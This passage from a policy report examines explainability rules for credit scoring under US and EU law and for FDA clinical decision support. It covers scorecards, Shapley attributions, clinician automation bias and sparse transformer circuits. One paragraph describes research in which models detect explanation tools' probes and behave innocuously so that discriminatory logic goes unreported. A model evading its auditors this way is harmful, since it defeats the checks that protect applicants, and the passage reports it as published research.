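### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

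Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to state the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the rule's text as reproduced on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, gives the official interpretation of the rule in *Comment for 1002.9*.

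That interpretation is strict about whether the reasons are accurate, but much less strict about whether applicants can understand them. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system scored, and the lender must include every principal one. It must disclose "age of automobile" if that was the reason, even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. But it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, or how long would have been enough. The lender need not give any fixed number of reasons, and the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

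The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed whether lenders must still give specific reasons when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons. In the accompanying press release, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that they must. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), lenders could not tick the nearest entry on the official sample forms' checklist of reasons if it did not accurately describe the real reason.

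The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with more than 60 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it cited the burden on companies and a plan to limit enforcement to what the statutes require, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". But Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn on 2 April 2026.

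The withdrawal of the circulars did not change the Act or Regulation B, which impose the duty the circulars interpreted. The official interpretation was not among the withdrawn documents. A lender with an opaque model must therefore still give each refused applicant accurate reasons, but the CFPB is less likely to check them.

Bank regulators have also loosened their guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 text that banks had used to validate their models. At the same time, the OCC, which regulates national banks, issued *Model Risk Management* (2026), which rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

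The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound, alongside comparison with other models. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. US law thus requires accurate reasons but does not require an understandable model or a test of the reasons.

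### The Austrian phone contract

European law requires a fuller explanation. The main authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which CK requested.

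The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also supplied a score that showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that the information was false and appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth and address;
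- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify the account.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person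 may see.

The ruling does not ban opaque models, but the explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so a merely plausible account is not enough. The explanation must also be intelligible, which makes it hard to comply by disclosing a large model in full. The rule also applies to companies that only supply scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that in 2023 the Court treated a score as an automated decision if the firm receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Article 86 of the AI Act adds little where this GDPR right already applies.

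The expert's list closely matches the description of a scorecard, the oldest kind of credit model. A lender using one could print the formula, the intervals and CK's values on a single page.

### Models that add up

A scorecard awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. It belongs to a family known as generalised additive models, which have the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ).

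The variable *y* is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise, so E[*y*] is the predicted probability of repayment. The function *g* converts that probability to a scale without upper or lower limits, usually the logarithm of the odds. The constant *b* is the starting value. Each *x*ᵢ is one factor, such as the number of missed payments, and *f*ᵢ is the rule that converts it into a contribution to the score. No factor's contribution depends on any other factor, so a person can read each rule separately.

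The models in the family differ in the shape of *f*ᵢ. In a scorecard, *f*ᵢ is a short table that gives each band of values a rounded number of points. The table is easy to read, but the score jumps between bands, so someone who uses 29% of their credit limit may score much better than someone who uses 31%. Other additive models use smooth curves instead of bands.

An explainable boosting machine, a method developed by Microsoft Research, learns the curves with decision trees. It starts with a crude prediction, fits a very small tree that uses a single factor to correct some of the remaining error, moves on to the next factor, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The developer can then add up all the trees for one factor and draw the result as one graph. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), the method's explanations of individual predictions are exact because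 they consist of the same contributions that produced the score.

Boosting in its usual form also adds up many small trees, but each tree can combine several factors. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that a person can interpret the individual trees, whereas the prediction emerges from the interaction of many. An explainable boosting machine can include some interactions as extra terms *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), each for one pair of factors. A developer can display each term as a coloured grid. Three grids are manageable, but 20 factors form 190 pairs, and a model that used them all would be hard to follow.

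An exact explanation of the model may still be a poor account of the applicant's finances. For instance, income and credit limits tend to rise together, so training may assign much of their shared effect to either one. Two additive models trained on slightly different data could then give the same applicant nearly the same score for different reasons.

### One set of points for the score and the reasons

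Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 160. An applicant uses 80% of her credit limit, has a two-year credit history, missed one payment in the past two years and made one other credit application in the past six months. She scores 110, so the lender refuses her.

The CFPB's interpretation allows the lender to select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average, either among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The figures in the table are invented.

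| Factor | Her points | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 15 | 40 | 25 | 42 | 27 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| Missed payments | 45 | 52 | 7 | 64 | 19 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 30 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Total | 110 | 162 | 52 | 172 | 62 |

Credit use comes first under both methods. But if the lender gives two reasons, the second is her short credit history under one method and her missed payment under the other. Both letters would be accurate, and the CFPB accepts both methods. A standard meant to produce consistent reasons would have to specify the comparison group.

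The points also correspond to a probability. If 20 points double the odds of repayment, and the odds at the pass mark are 20 to 1, then *b* is about −2.55 and each point adds about 0.0347 to the logarithm of the odds. The applicant's odds are about 3.5 to 1, so the model predicts a 22% chance that she will default, compared with 5% at the pass mark.

The scorecard can also supply the kind of information that the CJEU recommended. It awards 60 points for using less than 30% of the limit and 40 points for no recent applications. If the applicant reduced her credit use to that level, her score would rise to 155 and she would still be refused. If she also made no new applications for six months, it would reach 165 and she would pass, provided nothing else changed. Anyone with the scorecard can check this calculation without access to the lender's software.

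### Whether understandable models cost accuracy

Lenders would have little reason to object to a requirement to use understandable models if those models predicted as well as any other. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for a requirement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a complex model cannot be fully faithful, because a perfect explanation would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. She also argued that understandable models need not be less accurate when the data are structured and the factors meaningful.

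Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she proposed that organisations introducing opaque models should report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task.

A contest on credit data supports Rudin's view. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, released about 10,000 anonymised home equity credit applications, with 23 factors each, and invited teams to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that people could follow directly, and reported accuracy close to that of the best opaque models it had trained. This was only one dataset, though, and the credit industry had already refined its factors for use in scores, so it was an easier test than raw bank transactions would have been.

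Rudin's more general argument concerns what researchers call the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model whose error is within a small margin *ε* of the best:

*R*(*ε*) = {*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*},

where *F* is the class of models under consideration, *L* is the error and *f*\* is the best model in the class. If many different models predict almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The larger the set, the more plausible this becomes, but its size does not guarantee that it contains a simple model.

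Critics can reply with a proof that restricting the class of models never improves the best attainable fit to the training data and sometimes makes it worse. Let *G* be the interpretable models within a larger class *F*. The lowest training error in *G* can equal the lowest in *F* but can never be below it, because *F* includes every model in *G*. To see how the fit can get worse, suppose that borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds. A model that adds a separate term for each condition and applies a cutoff can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Adding one interaction term allows it to classify all four correctly.

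The proof does not establish how large the loss is, and lenders care more about accuracy on new applicants than on the training data. A larger class of models can fit chance patterns that do not recur, so the restricted model may predict just as well for new applicants, or even better. Only measurements can show whether it does. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

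Other recent work is compatible with this result but shows why some lenders will resist using interpretable models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* likewise describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. Yet *XNNTab* (2025), which proposes an interpretable neural network for tables, still treats boosted trees as the models to beat. A model with comparable accuracy across many datasets can still be less accurate on one lender's data. For a lender with 200,000 applications a year, a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions.

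Those errors deserve more weight than advocates of interpretability sometimes give them. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases without explanation and a doctor who errs in 15% but can explain every decision. They may be right that most people would hesitate to trust the tool, but relying on the doctor would mean 13 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. The case for requiring understandable models is much stronger in credit scoring because the measured gap in accuracy is usually small.

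Two models in the Rashomon set can be equally accurate overall, yet one may refuse an applicant whom the other would accept. The reasons in her refusal letter are then accurate, but the lender could just as reasonably have accepted her. An interpretable model makes this problem easier to see but does not remove it.

### Why explanations of opaque models are weak evidence

A lender that keeps an opaque model usually adds a tool that divides the score among the factors. Many of these tools use Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for sharing a payoff among players. The calculation starts with a baseline applicant and replaces the baseline values with the real applicant's values, one factor at a time. It records how much the output changes at each step and averages each factor's changes over every possible order.

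A model with two yes-or-no factors shows how much depends on the baseline. Let *x*₁ be 1 for high credit use and *x*₂ be 1 for a missed payment. The model *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ flags an applicant as risky only if both are 1. For an applicant with both, the output is 1.

The first baseline is (0, 0), a person with neither problem. If credit use changes first, the output stays at 0 until the missed payment is added, then rises to 1. In the other order, changing credit use causes the whole rise. Averaged over the two orders, each factor receives 0.5.

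The baseline could instead be (0, 1), a person with a missed payment but low credit use. Both people have a missed payment, so changing that feature has no effect in either order. Credit use receives 1 and the missed payment receives 0.

Both answers follow the method correctly. The model and the applicant are the same, but one letter would list two factors as equal reasons and the other would list only one. The share for credit use doubled even though its own baseline stayed the same, because the baseline for missed payments changed. This cannot happen in a purely additive model, where each factor's share is its own contribution minus the contribution of its own baseline value. The scorecard's reasons also depended on the comparison group, but an assessor could see exactly how each average entered the result.

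Such tools can therefore satisfy part of Regulation B more easily than the rest. They assign shares only to factors that the model uses, as the official interpretation requires. But whether the factors with the largest shares are the principal reasons depends on a baseline that the applicant never sees. A lender could try several baselines and keep the one that produced the reasons it was least embarrassed to give in its letters.

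Developers can also design models to deceive explanation tools. Phillips and colleagues described an attack on LIME in which a model behaves harmlessly when it detects the tool's artificial inputs, and the same attack works against Shapley-based tools. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building deliberately discriminatory models for which the tools reported innocuous factors as the most important.

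Explanations also have limits when they are used honestly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines methods, including Shapley values, whose shares add up to the change in output and combine in a simple way when models are added together. If the class of possible models is rich enough, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether a small increase in a factor would raise the output. This is a worst-case result and does not show that every explanation is useless, but an assessor who receives only the explanation cannot tell whether it is reliable.

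An assessor with access to the model can also check claims about what would have changed a decision. If the lender writes that the applicant would have passed with credit use below 30%, the assessor can change that value, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. This works even for an opaque model, as long as the assessor tests the version that made the decision. However, the lender still chooses which of many possible changes to report, and the assessor learns little about the rest of the model from confirming one of them.

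### When a person has to step in

Credit scoring needs intervention signals less urgently than medicine or transport. The most common signal is a referral to a person. The CFPB's interpretation describes systems in which a score in a "gray band" leads to neither approval nor refusal, and a person assesses the application. If that person refuses it, the lender's reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. A standard could set the band and add other triggers, such as missing data or values outside the range of the model's training data.

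An applicant can also start the process, because the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result for many automated decisions. Time is rarely critical, because an unanswered referral delays the loan without granting or refusing it. In the United States, the lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A clause would still need a time limit for contested refusals, or the delay could become a refusal in practice.

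An additive model makes the reviewer's task much easier. Suppose the applicant in the example proves that she never missed the payment. When the reviewer corrects the record, she gets 70 points for a clean history instead of 45, which raises her total to 135. The reviewer can see at once that the refusal stands. AESIA's forced-error test would suit this kind of review, although most research on whether people use explanations well has been in medicine.

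### A clause for credit scoring

All four parts of a testable requirement are available here. A standard could contain a clause such as this one, for any consumer credit decision that relies strongly on a score:

1. The score shall be a sum of at most 15 terms for single factors and three terms for pairs of factors.
2. The provider shall show the assessor every term as a table or graph, and shall define each factor so that applicants can check it against their own records.
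3. A factor that is the output of another model shall meet the same requirements.
4. The reasons for refusal shall be the factors with the largest shortfalls against a comparison group that the provider has fixed in advance.

The limits are illustrative, and a sector profile of the kind Bisconti and Galisai propose could set the actual ones. Some limit is necessary because even 15 factors with five bands each allow about 30 billion combinations, too many to check one by one. Under the clause, the whole model fits into 150 numbers, with 75 for the single factors and 75 for three five-by-five grids.

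An assessor could recalculate the score and the reasons for 300 randomly chosen refusals. If they all matched the letters the lender sent, the assessor could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all refusal letters were wrong. The assessor would not have to judge whether the model is "interpretable".

Without the third item, a lender could buy a score from an opaque model, enter it as a single factor and claim to have a very simple scorecard. The phone operator in the Austrian case relied on an outside score of this kind. The item would be hard for lenders to meet because suppliers guard their methods, and the US guidance acknowledges that banks may not receive a supplier's code or data. The supplier could disclose its terms to the assessor alone, much as the CJEU has a court examine trade secrets.

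Lenders will ask for an exception where the limits reduce accuracy. A standard could allow a larger model if it makes clearly fewer errors than the best compliant model on applications that were not used to develop either. This would turn Rudin's weaker proposal into a condition for using an opaque model. But a lender that wants the exception has no incentive to build a good compliant model, so the assessor or another independent party should build the comparison model. A small lender may find that too expensive and choose the scorecard anyway.

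The clause would not make lending fair. A postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity in an additive model as easily as in any other model, although an assessor would at least see how many points each postcode receives. The clause would also be harder on people with little credit history, who have few of the conventional factors in their favour. Some of them might get loans only if the lender's model can use hundreds of details of their bank transactions as evidence of reliability. Before setting the limit on factors, a standards committee would need to measure how many of these applicants the limit would exclude.

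## Medical decision support and the clinician's ability to check the basis

Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a ranked list of treatments. In the United States, some of this software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the professional can check the basis of its recommendations. This exemption depends on what the reader of the output can do, whereas the clause proposed above for credit scoring limits how a lender may build its model. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will use their own judgement, and experiments give good reasons to doubt this.

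### The exemption in US law

The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, excludes decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives its non-binding interpretation of them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or body sensors.
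2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of the four remains a device. Developers can still sell it, but the FDA may require clearance or approval first.

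The fourth criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not prescribe a structure for the model. The FDA recommends the same disclosures regardless of the software's complexity or whether it is proprietary, and it lists AI among the methods a developer might describe. A neural network could therefore meet the criterion, and a simple formula could fail it if its inputs are undisclosed. The criterion also refers to the software's intended purpose. The statutory test does not depend on whether clinicians actually carry out the review.

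The FDA issued final guidance on the criteria in 2022 and a revision on 6 January 2026. It did not invite public comment on the revision, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider unusual for changes of this size. The revision moved the exclusion of time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The National Law Review noticed a leftover reference to the old position, which the FDA removed in a corrected edition on 29 January.

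The exclusion fits better under the fourth criterion, because a clinician with too little time cannot review the basis for a recommendation. In practice, an alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device, so software that sends an urgent intervention signal cannot use the exemption.

The FDA does not say how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical, and Covington notes that this uncertainty dates from 2022. In its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

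### What developers should disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the input data, why they are relevant, and how to obtain them at sufficient quality;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
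- relevant facts about the individual patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

Developers may use another approach if it enables independent review. The guidance also advises them to put the information most relevant to the decision first and to avoid overloading the reader.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It fails because the clinician cannot find out which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developers validated it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the suggestion. Another tool suggests follow-up options for patients with a chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily steps. It passes because it displays those inputs, compares the patient with similar people and shows which days have missing data.

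An assessor can check these disclosures by reading the label and the screen, but must test with people to find out whether clinicians can use them to judge a recommendation. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", and does not specify the number of users, the task or the pass mark.

### Visible formulas and missed mistakes

The most tightly controlled tests of the underlying assumption are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a contribution for each feature. Some saw the formula, which included $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone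 in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

The key test was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's formula corrected the price less than people who did not, the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect. The published test statistics imply a small to moderate gap of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

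The people who saw the two-feature formula were also the best at predicting the model's output. Simulatability, meaning whether users can predict the output, is the property in the example performance clause at the start of this report. A standard that tested only for simulatability would have favoured a presentation that made users worse at catching a serious mistake.

Transparency did help the researchers, who chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see in the formula that the model would overvalue it. An expert with time to look for weaknesses may benefit from a visible formula even if it distracts someone deciding one case. The scorecard clause for lenders relies on that kind of expert.

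### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Doctors may be more careful than laypeople guessing prices for a small fee. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Clinicians judged the first two cases without AI to establish a baseline. According to MDedge, a medical news site, 226 clinicians then received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

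Jabbour and colleagues found that when clinicians used a standard model with explanations, their accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. Predictions from deliberately biased models reduced accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not offset the harm. The explanations openly showed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

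Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

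Software that analyses X-rays or mammograms fails the first criterion, so the FDA would regulate all these tools as devices anyway. The experiments test the idea behind the exemption and do not measure how exempt products perform. A tool that works from guidelines and laboratory results might be easier to check than one that reads images. But clinicians would still have to notice errors, and in these studies they often did not.

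### Explanations written by language models

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favour of explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and asked each to diagnose 20 published cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in different forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

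Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who received only the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

The researchers' own figures give little support to that explanation. When the diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists followed the bare diagnosis in 30.6% of cases and the step-by-step version in 30.4%. The radiologists also didn't seem to examine the reasoning closely. They accepted a correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the reasoning behind it was correct and 94.0% when it was flawed. The step-by-step prompt also produced correct diagnoses more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the bare diagnoses. When the researchers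 looked only at cases where all the versions were equally right or wrong, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant, though this left fewer cases to compare.

A more likely explanation is that the reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept good advice. This benefits patients, but it is not the independent review that the exemption depends on. The evidence on errors is also limited, because only four of the 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong.

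Of the formats tested, the ranked list performed worst. Radiologists followed its first entry in 63.3% of cases when the entry was wrong but the explanation was right, and in 80.0% when both were wrong. The comparison is uncertain because each format had errors in different cases. The result still raises doubts about the FDA's view that a list of options, ranked or unranked, is a typical way to support a professional's judgement without replacing it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others.

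### Automation bias and information overload

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt. The FDA expects both errors to become more likely under time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

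Laziness alone does not explain why clinicians stop checking a tool's recommendations. If the tool is right in 95% of cases, a clinician who checks every recommendation finds, on average, one error in 20 checks. Skipping a check usually does no harm and saves time, so each correct recommendation weakens the habit of checking. An explanation can make checking quicker, but a fluent one can also lead the clinician to think no check is needed.

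With information overload, a person who studies the model's formula has less attention left for the patient or the apartment, and may miss something unusual about either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this idea in their fourth experiment by showing some participants a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model's price more than the others did, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula was no longer significant.

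### Whether better explanations would work

Defenders of explanations can reply that these studies show only the faults of particular designs. The red message, a simple intervention signal triggered by an unfamiliar input, supports this reply, and the FDA's advice to point out unexpected inputs could lead to something similar. However, the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A real product would need a detector, which would miss some unusual inputs and flag some ordinary ones.

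It may also help if hospitals ask doctors to record a provisional diagnosis before they see the model's advice. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw its formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those who did not. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy mainly when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis. Asking for the doctor's view first may therefore protect against bad advice but make good advice less useful.

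Some studies find that explanations help people recover from errors. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople interpreted radiology reports. When both their first answer and the AI's prediction were wrong, seeing the explanation moved them towards the correct answer. The evidence that training helps is weaker. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that AI support brings larger benefits when combined with AI-literacy training, but that is not evidence that trained doctors catch more errors.

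A favourable result can also mislead if all the AI advice in the study was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so an explanation that merely made clinicians more likely to follow the advice would have done just as well.

The defenders are right that presentation makes a difference. If one design helps and another does harm, a regulator cannot infer from the disclosures that clinicians can review the advice, so someone has to test the finished product on the people who will use it.

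### A test with planted errors

A standard should require testers to measure how many planted errors representative users catch. AESIA's forced-error mode already works on this principle, but it doesn't specify a sample size or a pass mark. Researchers have run similar tests on a small scale. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, physicians read 16 cases, and the AI's list omitted the correct diagnosis in half of them.

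Suppose a developer wants to sell a tool that uses patient records to recommend changes to drug doses. An independent assessor recruits 40 of the tool's intended users, including nurses and pharmacists if it is meant for them. Each works through 30 cases, three of which contain a dangerous recommendation. Participants know that the tool can be wrong but not how often. An error counts as caught only if the final decision is medically acceptable, since rejecting one bad dose and entering another would not help the patient.

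| | Planted errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the test | 120 | 1,080 |
| Required true rate | At least 80% | At most 10% |
| Pass mark | At least 105 (87.5%) | At most 67 (6.2%) |

The pass marks are stricter than the required rates because a sample can be lucky. Decisions by the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 120 decisions by 40 people carry less information than 120 decisions by 120 people. If *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* is their correlation, the effective sample is

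*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.2, which the assessor would have to confirm in a pilot, 120 decisions count as about 86. For 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 80%, the observed rate must be at least

0.80 + 1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 86) ≈ 0.871,

or 105 of 120. A tool whose users really catch 90% of errors would pass this part about four times in five. One whose users catch only 80% would pass about one time in 20. The second pass mark follows from the same method and prevents users from passing by rejecting everything.

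The planted errors must be ones that competent clinicians would avoid without the tool. Even with correct suggestions, the very experienced readers in the mammogram study scored only 82.3%, below this pass mark, so a test with such cases would partly measure how hard the cases were. If suitable cases are not available, the assessor needs a second group that works without the tool. Ruling out a drop in accuracy of more than 10 percentage points would then take about 93 clinicians per group, assuming 80% accuracy without the tool and an 80% chance of passing a tool that does no harm. Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than twice that total, but a small developer might find a test of this size too expensive.

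Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so more deference to it might have produced more correct diagnoses in their experiment. Developers might therefore argue that overall accuracy matters more than catching errors. Although this is a serious argument for using accurate software, it is a poor one for exempting the software from regulation, because the exemption relies on the clinician as the safeguard. If patients are safest when clinicians simply follow the tool, their safety depends on the tool, and the FDA should examine it as a device.

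Like AESIA's test, this one includes frequent errors, which keep participants unusually alert. Making errors rarer would lengthen the test, since at one error per 100 cases, each participant would need to review 300 cases to encounter three. A single session cannot reproduce the fatigue of approving recommendations for months, which also affects people who supervise software agents. Hospitals could add occasional test sessions after the tool is in use.

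The assessor should choose the errors, preferably from the tool's real failures, since a developer would be tempted to plant obvious ones. Some of the errors should come with a convincing explanation. The assessor could also attach false explanations to correct recommendations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of this kind, in which clinicians did not know that the explanations in 10 cases were false. If users accept recommendations equally often with true and false explanations, they are not checking the basis for the recommendations.

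## Whether large language models can be made or shown to be understandable

In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 gave plausible reasons for some wrong diagnoses, and the radiologists could not check how it had reached those diagnoses. Large language models are much harder to examine than credit-scoring models. They take free text instead of a table with named columns, they can produce almost any text in reply, and nobody can look up what any one of their billions of weights means.

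A standard could either require developers to build the model so that people can follow its workings, as the clause for credit scoring does, or accept an opaque model and require someone to examine its internals after training. In both cases, developers and independent assessors are the ones who need to understand the model, since few users would study a diagram of a network.

### Models with most connections removed

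Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads these lists and adds to them. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while neurons combine the numbers within one token's list. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every number in the list, and each connection has its own weight.

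In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, effectively removing most connections. After each training update, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others, so training tends to keep each concept in one place.

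The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. To find the circuit behind each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average values while keeping its performance at a set level. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well. The model could still perform the tasks with everything outside the circuit frozen, but it performed badly when the researchers disabled only the circuit.

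One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. One early neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough for a person to check them all.

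A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. The model should therefore lose track of nesting in long lists, because the same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens but only 0.01 in 200. The researchers found this error in the model and in dense models of similar ability, so explaining one model helped them find a fault in others.

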